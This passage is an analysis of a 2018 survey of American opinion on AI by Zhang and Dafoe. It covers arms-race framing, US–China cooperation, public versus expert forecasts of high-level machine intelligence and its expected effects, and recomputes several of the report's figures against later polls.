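| War risks | 493 | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

### Racing and cooperating at once

About half of each group agreed with each statement, and people's views on military investment were almost unrelated to their views on cooperation, with a correlation of −0.05. If people had seen the policies as alternatives, the correlation would have been strongly negative, because most of those who wanted to invest would have rejected cooperation.

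A government can fund military research and still agree to common safety standards, so respondents who wanted both were not obviously mistaken. Yet Zhang and Dafoe headed their account with the advice that warning people about an arms race "requires explaining policy trade-offs", which suggests that respondents had overlooked a conflict. Respondents may also have seen more of a conflict than the correlation suggests, because people who tend to agree with any statement would have agreed with both, which raises the correlation.

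The correlation was −0.12 in the war-risks group, and Zhang and Dafoe concluded that these respondents were more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive. But the correlation was −0.06 in the control group, and with about 500 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the report's chapter on the subject, 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. This doesn't fit the other published numbers. Support for the two policies was almost uncorrelated, so the figure should be close to the share of all respondents who favoured investment, which was about half. The 29% may refer to one particular pair of answers, such as "somewhat" agreeing with both statements.

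### Where the 27% comes from

The only effect that passed the usual test of statistical significance was that the war-risks text decreased agreement with military investment. The share who agreed was 49% in the control group and 46% in the war-risks group. Zhang and Dafoe write that the text decreased agreement "by 27%", which could easily be misread as a fall of 27 percentage points or as about a quarter of the supporters changing their minds.

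The appendix has no table of effects for this experiment, but the 27% matches the relative fall in the average score. In the control group, 23.38% strongly agreed, 25.99% somewhat agreed, 8.88% somewhat disagreed and 4.93% strongly disagreed. People who neither agreed nor disagreed count as zero, so the answers contribute

(2 × 23.38 + 25.99 − 8.88 − 2 × 4.93) / 100 = 0.540.

Another 13.3% said they didn't know. The report's recoding rule assigns each of them 0.55, the average of everyone who gave an opinion. The control group's score is therefore 0.540 + 0.133 × 0.55 = 0.613.

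The same steps for the war-risks group give

(2 × 18.26 + 27.85 − 12.87 − 2 × 6.88) / 100 = 0.377,

and 0.377 + 0.125 × 0.55 = 0.446. The fall is 0.167 points, and 0.167 / 0.613 = 27%.

A percentage change means little on this kind of scale, because the zero point is arbitrary. If Zhang and Dafoe had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, and the fall would have been 5%. The average fell by a sixth of the distance between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree". Strong agreement fell from 23% to 18%, and disagreement of either kind rose from 14% to 20%. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary* is much more accurate in saying that the information "slightly decreases" support.

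### How solid the effect is

The fall of 0.167 points has a margin of error of about 0.14 before accounting for weighting, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to almost twice the estimate. Chance would produce a gap this large between 1% and 2% of the time. That meets the usual 5% threshold, but the experiment made six comparisons with the control group (three texts, each tested on two statements). The Bonferroni correction, which Zhang and Dafoe applied elsewhere in the report, would lower the threshold to 0.8%, which the effect would not meet.

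The common-humanity group read the same paragraph about uncontrolled weapons and catastrophic accidents, yet its support for military investment was nearly identical to the control group's. If information about the dangers had changed people's minds, it should have done so in both groups that read it. Together, those two groups averaged 0.52, which is not reliably different from the control group's 0.61.

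Perhaps the quotations explain the difference. Musk's is about world war and gives no way to avoid it, while Hawking's ends hopefully. Readers may also have reacted to the two men themselves, and the experiment can't separate the effect of what was said from the effect of who said it. Chance could explain the difference equally well.

The nationalist text did not increase support for military investment either. Support was slightly lower among its readers than in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

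### What the control group had already read

All four groups, including the control group, read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment compares different arguments about that race. It can't show how many people would have supported military investment if nobody had mentioned a race. Measuring that would have required a fifth group that read no opening text.

That gap matters because some critics see the idea of a race as the most influential part of the debate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the race narrative leads governments to claim to support responsible AI while they delay or weaken constraints. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* goes further and argues that the narrative may rest on misconceptions about China's AI goals.

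Later polling suggests that the opening could have raised support considerably. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). That 14-point rise is far larger than the effect of any of the four texts. However, Gallup's respondents could see that the second question changed the circumstances, which may have encouraged some to change their answer.

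Some of the control group had probably read the warning too. The printed questionnaire puts the 13 governance challenges before the experiment, and its description of the arms race challenge contains the same sentences about rushed deployment and accidents. Of the 2,000 respondents, 766 rated that challenge. If they answered in the printed order, nearly four in ten people in every group had already read the main argument of the war-risks text, which would have made the text's effect harder to detect.

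People rated the statements right after reading the text once, with no opposing argument and no time to forget it. In ordinary politics they would hear both sides repeatedly, and an effect this small could easily disappear. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing stronger material, such as opinion articles or videos explaining that military investment makes cooperation less likely.

### Which country seemed ahead

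Another question asked people to rate a country's AI research and development "compared with other industrialized countries". A random half of the sample rated the United States and the other half rated China:

| Rating | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the world | 10% | 7% |
| Above average | 36% | 45% |
| Average | 26% | 17% |
| Below average | 5% | 4% |
| Don't know | 23% | 27% |

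Of all respondents, 46% rated American research above average or better, and 53% rated Chinese research that highly. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures were 60% and 72%. The Center for the Governance of AI reports a difference in average scores of only 0.08 points on a scale from 0 to 3, with a 1% probability of arising by chance.

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that Americans underestimated both countries. Of the people presenting papers at a leading AI conference in 2017, 34% were based in the United States and 23% in China, and the two countries also had the most AI companies. But only one country can be the best, so "above average" is a reasonable rating for the one in second place. The evidence of underestimation is stronger for the United States, which ranked first on these measures but was rated best by only one respondent in ten. Americans may be modest about their country's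 science. In an earlier survey, 15% of the public called American scientific achievements the best in the world, compared with 45% of scientists.

No respondent in the experiment compared the two countries directly. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) describes a survey that asked for this comparison. In June 2026, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called them equal and 33% weren't sure. Men were more likely than women to put the United States ahead (18% compared with 7%), but in both groups more people chose China than the United States.

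In a global poll reported by Politico, respondents in key US-allied countries increasingly named China as the world's leader in AI (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*).

### Where cooperation seemed possible

Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely it was that the US and China "can cooperate" on five of the governance challenges, with each person rating three. Respondents rated cooperation most likely on making AI safe and aligned with human values, with an average likelihood of 48%, and least likely on preventing AI-assisted surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties, with 40%. The appendix implies about 45% for cyber attacks, 43% for a ban on autonomous weapons and 40% for supporting people who lose their jobs to automation.

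The low figure for surveillance did not surprise Zhang and Dafoe, given the two governments' different positions on human rights. That may be right, but the figure for supporting displaced workers was nearly the same, which human rights don't explain. More likely, people think of unemployment benefits as each country's own business.

None of the five averages reached 50%, although the report's heading for these results is that Americans "see the potential" for cooperation. On every issue, the most common estimate was the middle one, "equally likely as unlikely". People who chose it may have been expressing uncertainty more than making a forecast. The word "can" also leaves it unclear whether respondents were judging what the governments could do or what they would do.

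### Racing and cooperating in 2025 and 2026

Americans still want their country to lead in AI, but how strongly depends on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), based on the spring 2025 survey that Sargent and colleagues also used, reports that 37% gave American leadership the maximum rating of 10 out of 10. RAND called this a "resounding yes" to the idea of a race the country must win. A year later, however, Pew Research Center found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34% somewhat important, and 22% of little or no importance. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% thought it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

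Neither of those questions included a downside to leading. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. In that survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed, but there was no mention of a rival in the question.

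Naming China seems to make the choice harder. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Swartz, describes an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people in a September 2026 Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. "Stricter rules" may sound like less of a sacrifice than "slowing down", and Donald Trump's voters in particular gave priority to staying ahead.

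The clearest parallel to the 2018 result is an earlier Change Research poll, from March 2025. Most voters wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and most also wanted to keep the country's lead and slow China down. As in 2018, many people evidently held both views, and finding out which they put first required making them choose.

Support for international limits on AI weapons can also persist after people hear the opposing arguments. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's CISSM gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments on each side. Afterwards, 74% favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) hardly differed, though overall support was down from 81% in 2024. This is a stronger test than having people read a single paragraph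 and immediately answer a question, but it concerned a treaty covering all countries rather than an agreement with China.

Attitudes to China itself have softened. Responsible Statecraft cites a Chicago Council and Ipsos poll in which 53% of Americans preferred improving relations and cooperating with China, and 44% limiting its power. Cooperation on AI has also become official policy, at least on paper. According to *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026), the two governments agreed to work together on AI "guardrails" when Trump visited China in May 2026, one of the few concrete results of the summit.

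Zhang and Dafoe had hoped to ask Chinese respondents about cooperation too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some evidence on public opinion in China and the US. It found that Chinese respondents preferred national regulation of AI to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation.

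## When Americans expected high-level machine intelligence

Toward the end of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a kind of AI much more powerful than those in use, would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The median forecasts were a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Machine-learning researchers had recently put the chance at 50% by 2061, so the public seemed to expect HLMI about a generation earlier.

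### What respondents had to imagine

The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the report's chapter on these forecasts, defines HLMI as machines that can perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human of today at each task. The tasks include asking "subtle common-sense questions such as those that travel agents would ask". Respondents were to ignore tasks that law or culture restricts to humans, such as serving on a jury.

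"The median human at each task" is ambiguous. If it refers to everybody, a machine needs very little skill to qualify at surgery, because the median adult cannot remove an appendix. If it refers to people who do the task for a living, the machine has to beat a typical surgeon. The travel agent example may also have led some readers to think of conversational skill, although the economically relevant tasks include nursing, plumbing and cleaning.

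The researchers had answered a question that defined HLMI more strictly than the public survey did, as Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Under this definition, a single task that machines can't do better than people is enough to delay HLMI, and so is one that they do better but at a higher cost.

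### Where the 54% comes from

The printed question includes an instruction to use a slider, but it lists the same seven ranges used elsewhere in the survey. Zhang and Dafoe again coded each range as its midpoint. The table shows the weighted share of respondents who gave each answer, as reported in their appendix.

| Chance that HLMI will exist | Coded as | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
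| Less than 5% | 2.5% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 5–20% | 12.5% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| 20–40% | 30% | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| 40–60% | 50% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 60–80% | 70% | 21% | 18% | 12% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% | 11% | 22% | 14% |
| More than 95% | 97.5% | 7% | 18% | 41% |
| No forecast | – | 13% | 14% | 16% |

None of the coded answers is 54%, so no respondent can have given that forecast. For 2028, 47.8% of respondents chose the 40–60% range or a lower one, 39.2% chose a higher one, and 13.0% gave no forecast. The report's recoding rule assigns the people without a forecast the average of everyone who gave one:

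(2.5 × 4.46 + 12.5 × 8.19 + 30 × 14.84 + 50 × 20.34 + 70 × 21.08 + 87.5 × 10.69 + 97.5 × 7.40) / 87.00 = 54.1.

When all 2,000 respondents are ordered from lowest forecast to highest, the first 47.8% are at 50 or below. The next 13.0% made no prediction and were recoded to 54.1. The median falls in this group, so the 54% chance of HLMI attributed to the "median respondent" is a recoded value.

This calculation uses the published tables rather than the original code, but it reproduces the report's median and mean exactly. Among people who answered, the median response was the 40–60% option, which the questionnaire labels "equally likely as unlikely". The headline is therefore more precise than the answers it is based on. An accurate headline would have given the average forecast as 54%, or described the median forecast as about even odds.

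The other two headline figures match the responses. Among people who gave a forecast, the median for 2038 is the 60–80% range, coded as 70%. For 2068 it is the 80–95% range, and the published 88% is the rounded midpoint. The recoding doesn't explain the public's early dates either. For 2028, considerably more people chose a range above the middle one than below it.

Only 29 respondents gave HLMI less than a 5% chance of existing within 20 years, but 46 gave it less than a 5% chance within 50 years. HLMI can't be less likely to exist within 50 years than within 20, so at least 17 respondents either contradicted themselves or gave a forecast only for the later date.

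### From three answers to a single date

The Center for the Governance of AI also reports that Americans saw a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026. It got this second estimate by processing the same answers the way Grace and colleagues had processed the researchers' forecasts.

Each person's three answers are points on a curve that shows how the probability of HLMI grows over time. To fill in the years between them, the method fits a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. After t years the curve has reached

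F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ.

Here k controls the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis, while Γ(k) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. If a person gave the probabilities p₁₀, p₂₀ and p₅₀, the computer looks for the values of k and θ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

[F(10) − p₁₀]² + [F(20) − p₂₀]² + [F(50) − p₅₀]².

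The method then averages everyone's curves in each year. The aggregate forecast is the year in which this average crosses 50%.

The 2026 date adds little to the 54% average forecast for 2028. Because that forecast was already slightly above one half, the average curve had to cross 50% a little earlier. How much earlier depends on the shape of the gamma curve, since no respondent gave a forecast for any year before 2028. The curves also assume that HLMI will arrive eventually, so they cannot represent the view that it never will. Zhang and Dafoe left out the survey weights here because they had trouble combining them with the bootstrap, the repeated resampling that produced the margin of error. This probably matters little, because the weights changed the survey's other results only slightly.

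### The researchers' forecasts

Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 (21%) responded. The aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

Researchers' forecasts varied with where they had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The American public's forecast was therefore even further from that of researchers who had studied in North America than from that of researchers overall.

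Other surveys of the time produced similar or somewhat earlier dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050. Many of those experts may have been unusually optimistic. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh 2017) points out that 72 of the 170 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the most cited authors in the field. In Walsh's own survey, the median date among AI experts was 2061.

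### Why the public's dates were earlier

The gap may exist because the public and the researchers were forecasting different things. Zhang and Dafoe doubted this, partly because they thought the gap was too large for a difference in definition to explain. That argument is weak. Grace and colleagues asked some of their researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than people. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but the researchers' date for a 50% chance was 122 years away instead of 45. A change of wording that can shift expert forecasts by 77 years could also account for a gap of 35.

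Their other argument came from a July 2017 pilot that asked Americans on Mechanical Turk about "human-level AI". The median forecasts were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. Zhang and Dafoe write that a stricter definition made little difference, because the pilot used the one from Grace and colleagues. But the wording they quote describes computers that complete tasks "as successfully as the average human can". It doesn't require machines to do every task, or to be better or cheaper than people. The pilot shows that a different sample of Americans also gave early dates, but it can't show how Americans would have answered the question put to researchers.

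Two other surveys give better evidence against definitions as the explanation. Walsh asked experts and readers of a news article about AI when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Although both groups saw the same definition, the median non-expert said 2039, 22 years earlier than the median AI expert. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in late 2019, using a definition close to the one the public had seen, predicted a 50% chance by 2060. The easier definition hardly changed the experts' date, so it probably explains little of the difference between them and the public.

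The format of the question doesn't explain the gap either, at least if the public reacts to it as experts do. Respondents in 2018 gave probabilities for fixed years. Half of the researchers in the Grace surveys did the same, while the other half named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers given fixed years consistently produced later dates, so comparing the public with only those researchers would have shown a wider gap.

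A more promising explanation is that respondents tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale. The midpoints of the seven answer choices average exactly 50%, so people answering at random would, on average, have given HLMI a 50% chance of being developed by the first date listed. Respondents also gave middling probabilities to very different events elsewhere in the survey. In a question about risks to at least a tenth of the world's population, they put the chance that weapons of mass destruction would be used within ten years at 49%, on average.

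People defaulting to the middle of the scale can't fully explain these forecasts. The average for 2028 would still be 55% without everyone who chose the 40–60% range. The averages also rose to 70% for 2038 and 80% for 2068, whereas random answers would have averaged 50% for every date. Most people evidently thought about the dates, but some may have started from the middle of the scale and moved up. A survey could test this by asking one random group about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead and another about 20, 50 and 100. If the first group gave even odds for 2028 and the second gave even odds for 2038, the list of dates would be producing much of the forecast.

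Limited knowledge of AI probably contributed too. Most respondents had failed to recognise Google Search or Google Translate as AI, and they had little reason to know which human abilities machines still lacked. But this was probably not the main cause, because the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were only a little more cautious than the rest. Their median for 2028 was 50%, against 54% for everyone else, and that difference may come from the recoding. The averages, 48% and 55%, are a fairer comparison. The gap was wider for later years, reaching 69% and 81% for 2068.

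A technical degree is a poor measure of knowledge of AI, since many engineers have never worked on it. Even so, graduates with a general technical education still gave dates far from the researchers'. The most likely explanations seem to be that respondents favored the middle of the scale and that they were unfamiliar with AI. The second would contribute to the first, because people who know little about a subject have more reason to stay near the middle.

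### How the experts' date moved

For several years, the researchers' date hardly changed. Then, in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that it had moved forward by 13 years. These are the main surveys, with the year by which each group saw a 50% chance:

| Survey | When | What machines must do | 50% chance by |
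|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Walsh (AI experts) | 2017 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | Almost every task, better than the median human | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
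| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, almost four times as many as in 2022, because the team added researchers from four more publication venues. The added researchers held similar views to the others, so including them doesn't explain the earlier date. The 2023 forecast also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

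The question about occupations still produced a far later date, 2116. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two dates differ so much. Until this is explained, any single "expert date" deserves some of the same caution as the public's 54%.

Some of the researchers' shorter-term forecasts proved much too late. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in 2022 they expected AI to manage simple Python programming around 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. But researchers also pushed back their forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks they had forecast in 2016, so the researchers in 2016 had apparently expected faster progress on many tasks than their successors did.

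### Forecasts in 2026

The newest expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which describes an April and May 2026 survey about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition requires more skill than the 2018 one but leaves out physical work.

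The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, and the median date among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. People often quote such dates without mentioning the assumption. An 80% chance that it happens, combined with a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives only about a 40% chance by 2050.

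Other well-informed groups expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median participant in a survey about AI progress in 2025 expected HLMI by 2030. HLMI here meant AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which again leaves out physical work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the participants as roughly "junior AI professionals" with views common in the AI safety community, so they did not represent experts as a whole. However, their forecasts for that year's benchmarks were about right.

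Individual forecasters also change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026.

In 2018 the public expected faster progress than experts did, but on some questions experts now expect faster progress than the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037.

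Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found a similar order when they compared 10,980 American adults with 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's employees are an extreme comparison group because they build these systems and chose to work for a company that expects rapid progress.

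These polls do not prove that Americans now expect HLMI later than they did in 2018, because none of them repeated the earlier question. Making a single Nobel-level discovery is a different milestone from doing almost every job, and people often judge their own work harder to replace than work in general. People still give early dates when the questions are less specific. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports median forecasts of two years for AGI and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence, but the survey gave respondents no definitions of these terms. Public First found in two successive yearly polls that 56% and then 55% of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s.

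### The 2018 forecasts, eight years on

As of December 2026, machines do not yet meet the survey's definition. They surpass most people at a wide range of mental work, but the definition covers almost all economically relevant tasks, including physical ones such as wiring a house or bathing a patient. The curve-fitting method put the 50% point in 2026, which is nearly over. The forecasts for 2028 have 18 months left.

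The public's predicted dates nevertheless look less strange than they did in January 2019, because the expert consensus has moved towards them and AI progress continues to exceed some forecasts. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The public's median answer was three hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

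The even odds for 2028 may have come partly from respondents choosing the middle of the answer scale. If so, they would have given much the same forecast whether AI was about to speed up or to stall. The forecast therefore does not show that the respondents of 2018 knew something the researchers had missed.

The outcome will not show whether the 54% forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2028 was right, because a 54% forecast allows for either result. One can test a weather forecaster by collecting all the days with a 54% forecast of rain and checking whether it rained on about 54% of them. The same test can't be applied here because HLMI by 2028 is a single event, even though 2,000 people forecast it.

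A single outcome can still be evidence for one forecast over another. The public gave HLMI a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Suppose the researchers of 2016 would have given it 15%, a little more than the 10% they gave it by 2025. If HLMI has not arrived by 2028, the researchers will have assigned that outcome 85% and the public 46%, which favours the researchers' forecast by a factor of 0.85/0.46, or about 1.8. This is weak evidence. If HLMI does arrive by then, the outcome favours the public's forecast by a factor of 0.54/0.15, or 3.6.

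The outcome will be a stronger test of forecasts at the ends of the scale. About 7% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more than 95% likely by 2028, and about 4% thought it was less than 5% likely. One of these groups will have been badly wrong, if people can agree by then on whether machines have met the definition.

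## Whether high-level machine intelligence was wanted or feared

Slightly more respondents supported developing high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than opposed it, but more expected its long-run effect on humanity to be bad than good. Yet AI came near the bottom of a list of global risks when respondents rated, at the start of the questionnaire, how likely each was to cause widespread harm within ten years.

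### Support for developing it

In the survey, 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 27% opposed it, while 29% did neither and 12% didn't know. Few felt strongly, with 8% strongly in favour and 11% strongly against. On a scale from −2 to 2, Zhang and Dafoe found that support averaged 0.01 for HLMI, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.25 for AI in general. The 0.24-point difference had a margin of error of 0.04 points. People who supported one tended to support the other, with a correlation of 0.61.

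Support for high-level machine intelligence was higher among people with computing experience (45%, compared with 23% of those without), people with household incomes above $100,000 (47%, compared with 24% of those below $30,000), and men (39%, compared with 25% of women). All three differences remained in a regression on the demographic variables, though the income difference only barely did.

Education and age, which had predicted support for AI, did not clearly predict support for HLMI once the regression accounted for other characteristics.

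### Whether worry about advanced AI is mainly male

Zhang and Dafoe used the gender gap to challenge a claim that mainly men worry about advanced AI. Men were more willing than women to see HLMI built, whereas one would expect them to be less willing if the worry were mainly male. Zhang and Dafoe cite the psychologist Steven Pinker, who explained such a pattern through evolutionary psychology, and the researcher Kate Crawford, who argued that men have the privilege of not having to confront AI's other harms, such as biased algorithms.

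The argument is reasonable but indirect, because people can oppose a technology without fearing a catastrophe, for example because it would take their jobs. When Zhang and Dafoe ran a regression that accounted for each person's support for AI in general, the gender difference fell from 0.18 to 0.08 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Women's lower support for HLMI therefore seems to come largely from their lower support for AI of any kind. The question about HLMI's effect on humanity would have been a better test, but the report doesn't break those answers down by gender.

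Later polls fit Zhang and Dafoe's conclusion. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters and found that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults about "superhuman AI". Men made up 66% of those content for companies to develop it under current conditions, and women made up 55% of those who wanted to hold it back or prohibit it.

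### What people expected it to do to humanity

Respondents had to suppose that HLMI "could be developed one day" and choose one description of its overall impact:

| Expected long-run impact on humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

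In total, 34% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a bad outcome and 27% a good one. Since only 27% opposed developing HLMI, at least 7% expected a bad outcome without opposing development. They may have thought that someone would build it anyway, but the survey had no question about this. Respondents who expected a better outcome tended to support development more, with a correlation of 0.69.

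The 12% who chose this option did not necessarily expect AI to kill everyone. The option describes an extremely bad outcome and mentions human extinction only as a possibility, so a respondent who foresaw a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a future in which hardly anyone had work, could also have chosen it. Zhang and Dafoe's summary describes this group as expecting an extremely bad outcome "leading to possible human extinction", which links the two more closely than the option did.

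Respondents who gave an opinion and considered extinction the most likely outcome would presumably have chosen this option, so they probably made up no more than 12% of the sample. But many more may have thought extinction possible. Someone who saw a 20% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of a good future would probably have answered "on balance good". Measuring either group would have required a separate option for extinction or a question about its probability.

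### How the researchers' expectations compare

The machine-learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 had answered a similar question, but they gave a probability for each of the five outcomes instead of choosing one. On average, they gave 27% to "extremely good" and 9% to "extremely bad". Zhang and Dafoe scored the outcomes from −2 to 2 and reported an average of 0.08 for the researchers and −0.17 for the public. They concluded that the researchers were more hopeful.

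The two tasks can give different scores for the same beliefs. Suppose someone gives the five outcomes, from best to worst, probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Her expected score is

2 × 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.15 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.50.

Suppose a respondent thinks "extremely good" is the most probable outcome but sees a 10% chance of disaster. If she has to choose one outcome and picks the most probable, she scores 2, and the data don't record the 10%. The public's 12% and the researchers' 9% are therefore not comparable, because the 12% is a share of people and the 9% is an average probability. If every American had given the worst outcome a 9% chance and considered another outcome more likely, the public's figure could have been zero.

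The researchers' score of 0.08 is also hard to reconcile with their probabilities. The two extreme outcomes contribute 2 × 0.27 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.36. For a total of 0.08, the researchers would have had to consider "on balance bad" 28 percentage points more likely than "on balance good". Bad outcomes would then have been ten points more likely than good ones overall, yet Zhang and Dafoe describe the group as expecting more benefit than harm. Zhang and Dafoe may have divided each total by five, the number of outcomes, which would turn 0.40 into 0.08. In that case the researchers were considerably more hopeful than the published comparison suggests. The public's score of −0.17 does match the appendix, as the average among people who gave an opinion.

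### AI among 15 global risks

The questionnaire opened with global risks, which it defined as events that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Zhang and Dafoe adapted most of the 15 from a World Economic Forum list. The AI risk was that its consequences, intended or not, would cause "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment". Respondents rated how likely each risk was to occur within ten years and how large its impact would be, from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). These are some of the averages:

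| Risk | Likelihood within ten years | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather | 65% | 2.73 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely risk, and only the failure to address climate change had a lower average impact rating. But opinion on AI's impact was divided. About 15% of those who rated it called it "catastrophic", the same share as for a conflict between major countries. AI's average was lower because 22% called its impact minimal or minor, compared with 6% for such a conflict.

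These ratings seem to conflict with the answers about HLMI. Respondents on average gave HLMI a 54% chance of existing by 2028, and a third of them expected it to be bad for humanity. Yet respondents ranked AI low among the dangers of the same ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that either the average American did not regard AI as a substantial global risk, or people worried about its long-run effects but did not expect the harm within ten years. The second explanation fits the early forecasts only if people thought HLMI might arrive by 2028 and do its damage later.

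Part of the conflict comes from comparing a rank with a share of people. Of those who rated the AI risk, 28% thought it more than 60% likely to occur within ten years, not far below the 34% who expected HLMI to be bad. AI ranked low because even more people were confident that other risks would occur, including 63% for natural disasters.

The order of the questions may explain some of the rest. Respondents rated the global risks before reading anything about AI. If they answered in the printed order, they had read about five governance challenges before they reached the questions on HLMI, and about half had also read a warning that military AI could cause catastrophic accidents.

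### The inferred 80% risk

Zhang and Dafoe went on to combine the two sets of answers. If people believed that global catastrophic risks from AI come only from HLMI, they reasoned, the answers imply an 80% risk given that HLMI exists within ten years. They don't print the calculation, but it is presumably 45% divided by 54%, or about 83%. In full, the probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(HLMI) × P(harm if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(harm if no HLMI).

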